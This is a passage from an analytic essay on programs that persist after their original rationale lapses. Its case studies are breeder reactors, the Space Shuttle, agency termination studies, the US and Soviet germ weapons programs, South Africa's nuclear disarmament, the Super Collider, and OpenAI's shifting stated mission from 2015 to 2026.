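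Critics accept that fast neutrons burn the heavy elements better, but they doubt that it is worth the trouble. In a 1996 study for the Department of Energy, the U.S. National Academy of Sciences concluded that the benefits would be marginal and the costs very high. Each load of fuel burns only partly before workers have to reprocess it and return it to a reactor, so cutting the world's stock of these elements by 99 percent would take hundreds of years. A country would still need a deep repository at the end, and throughout that time it would be handling the plutonium that the original critics worried about.

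A reactor built to make plutonium would now have to destroy it. The change is technically easy, since operators can replace the uranium blanket with steel, as Russia did at the BN-600 to burn plutonium from weapons. Supporters can therefore defend the same reactor whether plutonium is scarce or abundant.

The timing counts against the American version of this argument. The Department of Energy proposed a program of waste-burning reactors in 2006, ten years after the study it had funded advised against the idea. New evidence could have justified reconsidering it, but the Obama administration was also unconvinced and dropped the plan for commercial reprocessing in 2009.

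The waste reason, as supporters usually state it, is also very hard to refute because nobody now alive will see the result. A narrower version could be tested within a decade, such as a promise to recover a set amount of americium and burn most of it by 2035 at a stated cost. Current evidence supports that kind of research much better than it supports building a fleet of reactors.

### Japan

Japan's official plans give an unusually clear record of how the projected date for commercial breeder reactors grew later. Cochran and colleagues list the projected year from each plan.

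| Plan | Expected year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1970 | 14 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 13 |
| 1987 | 2020 to 2030 | 33 to 43 |
| 2000 | 2030 or later | at least 30 |
| 2006 | 2050 or later | at least 44 |

The 2006 policy also set a 2025 deadline for a demonstration reactor. The 2026 white paper projects one by 2050, so the date has slipped by 25 years in about 20 years.

The main prototype, Monju, began supplying electricity in August 1995 and had a serious sodium fire that December. It barely ran again, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. The smaller Joyo reactor has been idle since 2007. In April 2026 its operator postponed the restart for a second time because the nuclear regulator wanted more geological data, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum expects Joyo to contribute to research on waste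 and help produce isotopes for treating cancer.

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has the same problem. In 2024 its owner announced the 27th delay since construction began in 1993, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The white paper still puts completion in the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the chapter on Japan in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, thinks the program survives for social and political reasons. A law assigned a state agency to develop breeders, and towns that accept nuclear plants receive billions of yen a year. Above all, power companies are running out of room for used fuel. They can send it to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and breeders are the ultimate justification for that plant.

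Used fuel has to be stored, but that doesn't require a breeder. Air-cooled steel or concrete casks can store it for decades. Japan opened a cask storage facility at the Ikata power station in July 2025, and the regulator has approved others. If these facilities spread, the breeder program's managers will lose their most practical reason for continuing it, and it will be worth watching whether the program then shrinks.

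### India, Russia and the United States

India has mostly kept its original reason for pursuing breeder reactors. In the 1950s, Homi Bhabha, the first head of its atomic energy commission, based his plan on the country's having little uranium but a great deal of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into fuel. Heavy-water reactors would make plutonium. Breeders would use that plutonium to make more fuel, including a form of uranium bred from thorium, and a last generation of reactors would run mainly on thorium. The IAEA calculated that India's 60,000 tonnes of usable uranium could run about 10 gigawatts of its present type of reactor for 40 years, or 530 gigawatts for a century with breeders and repeated recycling.

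Even so, the premise has weakened. India can now import uranium, which other countries largely refused to sell it before 2008, so the argument has shifted from a lack of fuel to the risk of depending on foreign suppliers. A stockpile would partly address that concern. By rough arithmetic, ten years' supply for India's present reactors would be about 15,000 tonnes and cost about $4 billion at the 2024 peak price. That amount would do little for the much larger fleet India hopes to build.

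The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam started its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026), though the original plan was for 2010. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) reports that the estimated cost has risen from 3,492 to 8,181 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). It also reports that the plant that will reprocess the reactor's fuel, once due in 2014, is now due in December 2029. Until that plant opens, India can't show at full scale that it can recycle the fuel the reactor breeds.

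Nuclear News' *India's PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) notes that the government's announcement left out the delay, and that in 2008 officials planned to have five more breeders running by 2020. The current plan is for six, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

India also keeps the reactor outside international inspection. Cochran and colleagues estimate that it could make 90 to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 20 to 30 warheads. This doesn't prove that the reactor has a military purpose, but if it has one, that purpose would remain however far the price of uranium fell.

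The Soviet program began in 1949, also from fear of a uranium shortage. Geologists found large deposits in Kazakhstan in the 1960s and 1970s, which weakened that reason. Kazakhstan became independent in 1991, so Russia has some grounds for fearing a shortage again. Its program now has other goals, including burning waste. The BN-600 still runs, a larger reactor joined it in 2014, and a lead-cooled one is under construction. The World Nuclear Association expects work on a commercial model, the BN-1200, to begin around 2027. Russia has come closest to making fast reactors routine, though Cochran and colleagues think the BN-600 owes its good operating record to managers who kept running it through the fires.

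In the United States, supporters of the Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State kept looking for new uses for it after its original purpose was gone. Congress authorized the reactor in 1967 to test breeder fuel, then in 1983 cancelled the breeder it was meant to serve. The reactor ran until 1992. Supporters later suggested using it to make medical isotopes and tritium for nuclear weapons, and they were still proposing uses in 2010, when the fuel and sodium had already been removed. Making isotopes is a respectable purpose, but when the owners of idle fast reactors in two countries both propose it, it is reasonable to ask whether anyone who wanted isotopes would have chosen a fast reactor to make them.

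Congress also ended funding for a newer fast test reactor in 2022. But in 2026 the nuclear regulator issued a construction permit for Natrium, a sodium-cooled plant that the private company TerraPower is developing. Natrium is not designed to breed fuel. TerraPower is selling it as a source of steady power, with a tank of molten salt that stores heat for hours of high demand. That reason can be proved wrong quickly, because customers can compare Natrium's price with the prices of other ways to produce and store electricity.

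### A shuttle without a station

The Space Shuttle lost a reason for existing before it was built. In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a large space station, a reusable shuttle to carry people and supplies there, and eventually a trip to Mars. President Nixon did not want to pay for all of it. In 1970 NASA put off the station but kept the shuttle, which no longer had a station to supply.

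NASA had spent very little on the shuttle at that point, so past spending can't explain why it kept pursuing the program. James Fletcher, NASA's head, gave other reasons in a November 1971 memo to the White House. He argued that the country could not give up human spaceflight, that the shuttle was the only worthwhile new human spaceflight program possible on a modest budget, and that starting it soon would help aerospace employment.

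The public case for the shuttle was that a reusable vehicle would save money by replacing nearly all of the country's throwaway rockets and carrying every kind of satellite. Nixon approved the shuttle in January 1972 and promised that it would "take the astronomical costs out of astronautics." To win the Air Force's support, NASA had already agreed to a large cargo bay and to wings that would let the shuttle steer far to either side of its path on the way back to Earth. Both made the shuttle heavier and harder to build.

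George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, had already promoted a cheap shuttle in 1968, but as a way to supply a space station. Cheap launches became the main justification only after the planned station was dropped.

### Planned and actual flights

NASA hired the consulting firm Mathematica to test the economic case for the shuttle. Its economists found that the shuttle would pay for itself if it flew about 25 to 30 times a year, and their main scenario had 514 flights from 1979 to 1990. Much of the saving was supposed to come from satellites, which engineers could build more cheaply if astronauts could bring them back for repair.

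The case for the Shuttle depended on many flights because most of the costs were fixed. If a launch site and its workforce cost $3 billion a year (an invented figure), that comes to $60 million per flight with 50 flights a year and $600 million with five. Officials at the White House budget office doubted the forecasts and pressed for a smaller vehicle.

The first shuttle flew in April 1981. By the end of 1990 it had made 38 flights, with a peak of nine in 1985. Over thirty years the fleet flew 135 times, or between four and five times a year. NASA had predicted that each flight would cost about $10 million in early-1970s dollars, or roughly $50 million in 2010 dollars. The policy researchers Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in 2011 that the actual average during the years of operation was about $1.2 billion. Their figure includes upgrades and overheads that the forecast left out,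 but differences in accounting can't fully explain a more than twentyfold gap.

The cost argument for the shuttle could at least be tested by counting flights, and by 1985 the shuttle was flying far less often than it needed to break even. But nobody had written down what should happen in that case, and NASA tried to rescue the argument by aiming for 24 flights a year, which made the program more dangerous. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated found that the pressure to fly more often had strained the program.

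In August 1986, Reagan took commercial satellites off the shuttle, and the Air Force moved most of its satellites back to single-use rockets. Little was left of the 1972 case for the shuttle, though it could still carry people, and its crews could repair satellites in orbit, as they did with the Hubble telescope in 1993.

### The station as a destination

In January 1984 Reagan had told NASA to build a permanent space station within a decade. After long delays and several redesigns it became the International Space Station, and shuttle crews began assembling it in December 1998, almost thirty years after Agnew's group had proposed a shuttle and a station together. Each program helped justify the other, because NASA needed the shuttle to build the station and the station gave the shuttle a destination. Two programs that justify each other have to be tested as one, in this case by asking whether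 the station's research and diplomacy were worth the cost of both.

By 2003 no other vehicle could easily deliver the remaining American, European and Japanese sections of the space station, which engineers had shaped to fit the shuttle's cargo bay. That February *Columbia* broke up while returning from a research flight unrelated to the station, killing another seven people. In January 2004 President George W. Bush decided that the shuttle would finish the station and then retire, with 2010 as the target. Finishing the station was a much better reason to keep flying than cheap launches had been, because the task would end.

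It still carried a heavy risk. *Columbia* was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights, and at that rate of about 1.8 percent, the chance of losing at least one more in the 22 flights that followed was about one in three. NASA had made changes that probably lowered the risk, including less foam on the fuel tank and inspections in orbit. The astronauts had volunteered and knew far more about the danger than people who live near a reactor usually do. All 22 flights landed safely, the last in July 2011. This is weak evidence that the risk was small, because even with a one-in-three chance of losing a shuttle, all 22 would land safely two times out of three.

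## Comparing with programs that were stopped

MIRV, the American missile build-up and Japan's breeder reactors all continued after an important reason for them was gone. They are well known partly because they lasted. Few people write memoirs or histories of a project that a government drops in its third year, so people looking for examples mostly find programs that survived, and survival looks normal. Correcting for this selection problem requires first counting how often programs end, and then looking closely at some that did.

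### How often organizations end

The belief that government bodies almost never die owes a lot to Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Kaufman, a political scientist, listed 175 agencies that existed in the American executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27 of them, or 15 percent, had disappeared by 1973. He called the work a pilot study. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out that he also admitted his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity."

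*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) explains why Kaufman's study missed agencies that had closed. Kaufman compared lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973, so an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 was on neither list. The 1973 list added 246 newer agencies, but none of them could count as closed, because he had found them by looking at what was still open. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close.

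Lewis instead studied all the agencies he could find in the government's official manual that were founded between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, research and multinational bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He reports this as 62 percent, but it is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Boin and his co-authors followed 63 agencies that the Roosevelt administration set up between 1933 and 1936, and found that 16 still existed in 2007. Dividing the number of agencies that ended in each study by the total years its agencies existed makes the results comparable.

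| Study | Sample | What counts as an ending | Share ended | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies open in 1923 | Missing in 1973 | 15% | about 0.3% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies | Abolition, merger or split by 2007 | 75% | about 2.5% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies founded 1946–97 | Abolition, or a change of name, place and function | 59% | about 3.9% |

Lewis's agencies died at about twelve times the rate of Kaufman's. Part of the gap is real, because agencies that had already lasted until 1923 were more likely to survive than new ones. The rest comes from how Lewis defines death. In 1995 Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. It also closed the National Biological Service, but moved most of the staff and functions to the Geological Survey. Lewis counts both as deaths, and he notes that another agency usually takes over a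 dead agency's functions. The 59 percent figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of how often risky activities stop.

Companies show a similar pattern. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms and finds that old ones died at about the same rate as young ones. But many of those deaths were mergers, after which the factories may have kept running as before. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of this kind and was surprised to find the highest average death rate in the American federal government, with private companies second.

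### Alive, dead or neither

An organization can also stay open after it stops achieving anything. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international organizations that existed to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organization as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance and common language. It was a "zombie" if it still had some activity but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the yearbook of international organizations left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

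Gray recoded each organization every year, so these figures are a better guide to how much time organizations spend in each state than to how they end up. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, was coded as a zombie from 1994 and as alive again in 2013, after its first full meeting in eighteen years. Gray's 10 percent therefore can't be compared with Lewis's 59 percent, which is the share of agencies that had ended by a certain date. In another count, 39 percent of 561 intergovernmental bodies founded since 1815 had ceased to exist by 2015.

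The zombie label also depends on judging an organization by its original goal. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, but it became an effective peacekeeper from 1990. Gray allowed for such cases in her statistics. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), she replaced the three categories with four: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. She now argues that an organization that merely keeps meeting may preserve legal powers and experience its members will need later.

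None of these researchers counted how many programs stopped after losing their original reason, which is what an outside judge most wants to know. Boin and his colleagues come closest. Eight of the New Deal bodies they studied existed to provide relief during the Depression, and these lasted 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. This suggests that governments close programs when the need for them passes, at least when the need is as easy to see as mass unemployment.

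### Nixon ends the American germ weapons program

The United States began its biological weapons program during the Second World War because it feared that Germany or Japan would use germs and wanted to be able to retaliate in kind. Hydrogen bombs weakened that reason in the 1950s, since a country that can destroy an attacker's cities does not need anthrax to deter an attack. But the program continued for more than a decade afterwards.

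In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger ordered one involving the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency. In a separate report, the president's science advisers recommended giving up germ weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been campaigning against them, sent Kissinger a paper. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using germ weapons.

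The reviewers treated germs, toxins and chemicals as separate questions, which let Nixon drop the first without giving up the others. The case against germ weapons was that they act slowly, spread unpredictably and add little to a nuclear arsenal. They are also cheap, so a large American program might teach poorer countries how to build a weapon that threatened the United States. Dropping them was also politically useful, because the Army had been in trouble since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near its Utah testing ground after a nerve gas trial, and other governments were criticizing American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

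Nixon announced the end of the U.S. biological weapons program on 25 November 1969 and extended the ban to toxins the following February. Technical failure can't explain the decision. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the program had just come to fruition after 25 years of work. Trials in the Pacific had shown that a sprayed cloud could infect animals many miles downwind, which makes the argument that the weapons were unpredictable look somewhat convenient. The argument about nuclear weapons did not depend on how well the biological ones worked.

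The Army destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972, including anthrax and tularemia bacteria in Arkansas and large amounts of a fungus that kills wheat. Reporters watched some of the work, and the National Cancer Institute took over laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Research on defences continued. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison in a laboratory freezer, despite the president's order to destroy such stocks.

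### The Soviet program goes the other way

The Soviet military heard the same argument at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes a faction in the defence ministry in the late 1960s that thought germ weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary now that the country had a strong nuclear force. The faction lost. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons.

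The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons program before the Biological Weapons Convention, although the expansion is often described as a reaction to the treaty or a betrayal of it. The treaty made cheating easier because the final text dropped a British proposal for on-site inspection. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and a test island in the Aral Sea, and it could make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

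The two men who did most to win approval were Yefim Smirnov, a general who had been in charge of germ weapons since 1954, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's highest body. Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had crippled by backing a crank, Trofim Lysenko. Colleagues attribute to him the remark that nobody would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, though former weapons scientists mostly agreed that he was the program's most influential backer. If they are right, supporters of genetic engineering had a solution and needed a problem, much as the garbage can model predicts, and the American threat was the problem that the generals would fund.

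The American germ weapons threat no longer existed, but scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing such weapons. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov told his superiors that the Americans had simply moved the work into companies and universities. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to a former American weapons laboratory and later complained that it had been superficial. Seeing an empty laboratory can't persuade people who believe the work has moved somewhere secret.

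American officials made this worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviets false information about their weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent reported that the program was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year. Its effect is disputed. Leitenberg interviewed former officials and scientists and concluded that the operation did not affect the decision to break the treaty. But *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes an earlier book in which Leitenberg and Zilinskas argued that the Soviets appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they believed the Americans were doing so. Both could be true, since the decision to have a program is separate from the decision about how much anthrax to make. The party documents Leitenberg cites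 never mention the double agent, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and reveal little about what anyone believed in 1971.

The false belief persisted because secrecy excluded the people who might have corrected it. The program was classified above nuclear weapons, and very few officers or civilians had clearance. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known from their own reports that the Americans had stopped. This is an inference, like much of his account of the decision, because the Soviet documents remain closed. If he is right, these officials knew the premise was false while laboratory staff were still being told it was true.

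New leaders did not end the program. A senior laboratory director defected to Britain in October 1989, and British and American officials then pressed Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew about the program but denied that it existed, and his military officers regularly lied to him. Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same officials in their jobs. Leitenberg says nobody outside knows when, or whether, it completely stopped.

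### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its scientists started in the early 1970s by studying explosives for mining, but by the end of the decade they were working for the military. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the bombs had been a deterrent against Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. The plan was to reveal a bomb in a crisis so that the United States would step in.

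By de Klerk's account, South Africa's original reason for having nuclear weapons had lapsed by the time he took office in 1989. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw about 50,000 soldiers from Angola, neighbouring Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. In February 1990 de Klerk ordered six finished bombs and a partly built seventh dismantled. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and international inspectors later checked what was left of the program. The country kept its highly enriched uranium, roughly 220 kilograms, so it could have rebuilt the weapons faster than a country starting from nothing.

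De Klerk also stopped the program to end his country's isolation, and many people suspect that his government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to the African National Congress. He lifted the ban on that party in the same month he ordered the dismantling, so the timing fits either explanation. Officials destroyed most of the program's papers before the public announcement, which makes his account hard to check. But whichever motive mattered more, the Cuban withdrawal shows that the stated premise had changed.

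### Congress cancels the Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel south of Dallas in which physicists would smash protons together to find out where particles get their mass. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was above $10 billion, and Japan had not made the large contribution that American officials had hoped for.

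Supporters offered more reasons for the collider as its cost rose. They said it would keep the United States ahead of Europe, train young scientists, create jobs, and improve the magnets used in medical scanners. Some of these benefits were real, but nobody would have built a collider mainly to improve scanners. The argument about national prestige also weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed.

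Twenty-five states had bid to host the collider, and their representatives had reason to support it until Texas won in November 1988. After that, most of the money was going to other members' districts. The 1992 election brought 110 new members into the House, many of whom had promised to cut the deficit, and removed a president from Texas. Government auditors and a House committee criticized the project's management. In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 to end the project, although President Clinton had asked to continue it. The Senate tried to save it, but the House refused again in October. By then the project had spent about $2 billion and dug 23 kilometres of tunnel, and Congress set aside another $640 million to shut it down.

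The original reason for building the Super Collider still held when Congress canceled it. Physicists still did not know where mass came from, and they needed a machine of roughly this kind to find out. A European collider found the particle they were looking for, the Higgs boson, in 2012. The case therefore shows that Congress can abandon a project after spending $2 billion on it, but not whether Congress is more likely to do so when the original reason is gone.

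### What the stopped programs shared

| | US germ weapons | South African bombs | Super Collider | Soviet germ weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leaders | Nixon, 1969 | De Klerk, 1989 | 110 new House members, 1993 | Gorbachev, 1985, and Yeltsin |
| Outside review | Other departments and science advisers | None before the decision | Auditors and a House committee | None |
| Visible cost | Bad publicity over Army testing | Isolation, mostly over apartheid | An estimate that more than doubled | Hidden, even after Sverdlovsk |
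| Defenders | Joint Chiefs, with little support elsewhere | A few hundred staff, sworn to secrecy | Texas and the physicists | Senior generals and scientists |
| Outcome | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Expanded |

New leadership is the only feature with good evidence beyond these cases. Lewis found that agencies were about 67 percent more likely to end in a given year when the president came from a different party than the one in office at their founding. The risk rose much further when the other party had also taken Congress. Turnover isn't necessary, since Democrats created the New Deal bodies and also abolished 83 percent of those that ended. It isn't sufficient either, as Gorbachev and Yeltsin showed. Gorbachev depended on officers who lied to him, whereas Nixon could ask people outside the program what the weapons were good for.

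A weak constituency probably also makes a program easier to stop. The House voted on the space station the day before it voted against the collider, and the station survived by 216 votes to 215. Like the collider, it was late and over budget and faced the same new members and deficit, but it had contractors in many more states. Money can also be the obstacle to stopping, as it was at Shoreham.

Four cases chosen by hand can't establish much more than this. Suppose half of all programs have some feature that makes no difference to whether they stop. The chance that the three stopped programs have it and the one that continued lacks it is 1 in 16. Someone who tries ten such unrelated features has nearly an even chance of finding at least one that fits all four cases. The cases also differ in ways the table doesn't show, since the collider endangered hardly anyone and South Africa's program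 was tiny.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) argues that researchers need to study organizations that closed as well as those that survived before they can say which features help an organization survive. The same applies to a single program under suspicion. An outsider should list the programs that lost a similar original reason in the same period before finding out which of them closed. For the American germ weapons, that list would include every weapon, including forgotten ones, whose main purpose hydrogen bombs had taken over by 1960.

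## Tracing OpenAI's stated purpose, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. Ten years later its business was worth about $500 billion. It was still building more capable AI, but its leaders' stated reasons for doing so had changed. They regard the work as dangerous. In February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, they promised to operate "as if these risks are existential", meaning that AI might threaten humanity's survival.

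Many of the OpenAI founders' emails became public within about nine years because one founder sued the others, whereas outsiders waited decades for the private papers on MIRV and the atomic bomb. This makes it possible to judge, while the program is still running, whether each change of reason was a sound succession or a weak replacement, though the verdict should stay undecided where the evidence is missing.

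### The premises of 2015

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders argued that human-level AI might arrive without much warning, so there should be a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

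They were blunter in private. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals.

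| Premise | Source | Audience | Date | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the development of AI | Altman's email | Musk | May 2015 | An international ban that developers obey |
| One powerful company, probably Google, may control advanced AI | Altman's and Musk's emails | Each other | 2015–16 | Several independent developers at about the same level |
| Publishing research and spreading the technology widely will help | Founding announcement | Public and possible recruits | December 2015 | A serious attack or accident that depended on published work |
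| Researchers who owe investors nothing can focus better on what is good for people | Founding announcement | Public and possible recruits | December 2015 | Evidence that for-profit laboratories are just as careful |
| Donations can pay for a leading laboratory | Implied by the announcement | Public and possible recruits | December 2015 | A bill larger than donors will meet |

The announcement is somewhat weaker evidence of OpenAI's purpose because it was partly meant to recruit staff. Three days before it came out, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk proposed the $1 billion figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. The non-profit eventually raised about $137 million in cash.

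The wording of the announcement on OpenAI's website had changed by June 2026. In that version, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on the day of its release, when the phrase ended "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The edit may have been meant only to tidy an awkward phrase, but it removed the sentence's only limit on distribution. Outsiders should save a program's founding documents early or look for copies that the program does not control.

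### Openness

Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is blacked out in the published emails warned Musk that giving away AI research could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

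That March, Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a magazine's fact checker that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI made a similar point publicly in its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important.

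OpenAI has since given two accounts of this change that are hard to reconcile. In 2023 Altman wrote that OpenAI had once thought it should release everything, and that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness." The emails don't support this, since in June 2015 he already expected a continuing discussion about what to share. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) argued instead that the mission had never implied giving away artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It quoted Sutskever's email as proof but ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

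Safety is a sound reason for OpenAI to publish less, but only when the results would be dangerous to share. A laboratory should not publish a method for making a pathogen just because it once promised openness, and OpenAI's founders had this worry before they had anything to sell. Secrecy also protects a business from competitors, however, and outsiders can't tell how much of what OpenAI now withholds would be dangerous to share, because they can't see it.

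### Why the laboratory needed investors

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that good ideas mattered more than large computing clusters. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, because researchers could now speed up a large experiment by running it on hundreds of processors. Previously, a large cluster had only let them run many experiments at once. The smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had therefore grown 10 to 100 times. In July he guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI had about 600 graphics processors, and he estimated that one Google research group had about 100,000.

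In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that it needed billions of dollars. The emails published there include one from 21 July 2017 in which Brockman wrote that the organization should become a for-profit in 2018. The leaders therefore knew by the middle of 2017 that donations would not be enough to fund their plans. The public learned of the new plan in March 2019, about twenty months after Brockman's email, although the Charter, published in between, had mentioned a need for "substantial resources".

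The plan was a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that its first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, noted how awkward it was for a laboratory that had opposed corporate control of AI to take a giant corporation's money. Altman openly said he expected to need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019).

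This reason passes most of the tests for a replacement. The technical evidence for the importance of computing power came before the change and later proved correct. In November 2015, Musk had also suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit, so the idea existed before the money ran short.

The argument for the 2019 change is weakest in its assumption that OpenAI had to be a leading developer. Sutskever's immediate request in July 2017 was for 5,000 processors, at a cost of at most $18 million over the following year, which donors could have met. The billions were the forecast cost of having "the best AI results each year". A laboratory that tested other developers' systems would have needed far less. OpenAI argued in its Charter that safety work and policy advice alone "would be insufficient" and that it had to be at the cutting edge. This was a reasonable bet given Google's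 lead, and anyone who accepts it can consider the 2019 change a sound succession. Someone who rejects it will think that OpenAI expanded its part in a race it should have stayed out of.

One part of the 2019 plan lapsed almost at once. OpenAI said it would concentrate on research rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. By its own later account, it needed to show investors some revenue by 2020, so it built a product. It also says that real users taught it things about safety that it had not learned in the laboratory. That may be true, but OpenAI discovered this benefit along the way, and its need for money determined when it built the product.

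### Nine years of tax filings

American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in the OpenAI non-profit's filings for 2016 to 2024 and marks every edit.

| Filing for | What changed |
|---|---|
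| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" for humanity as a whole, free of financial pressure; "help the world build safe AI technology"; build AI as part of a larger community and share plans openly |
| 2018 | The part about the larger community and sharing plans is gone |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI, and will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
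| 2022 | "Safely" appears before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The 2021 edit brought OpenAI's filing into line with a plan that was already six years old. Altman had described the mission in June 2015 as creating the first general AI, and OpenAI had said in the Charter that it would try to build AGI directly. So although the edit made a large change to the stated purpose, from helping others to building the technology, it isn't evidence of a new plan.

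The phrase about being unconstrained by financial return, by contrast, stayed in the filings too long. It remained through 2023, four years after OpenAI had set up a company to attract investors. On a generous reading, the phrase described only the non-profit that submitted the filings, but someone who relied on them would still have learned very late that OpenAI was seeking investors.

The last edit drew the most attention, mainly because it removed the word "safely". Gioino (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word had been in every earlier filing. In the texts reprinted in the article, it appears only in 2022 and 2023, though "safe AI technology" had been there since 2016. The article also reprints six versions, which makes five changes, not six. The first mistake matters because removing a founding promise would be worse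 than removing an adverb that had been there for two years. The article was right, however, that the last edit removed all mention of safety.

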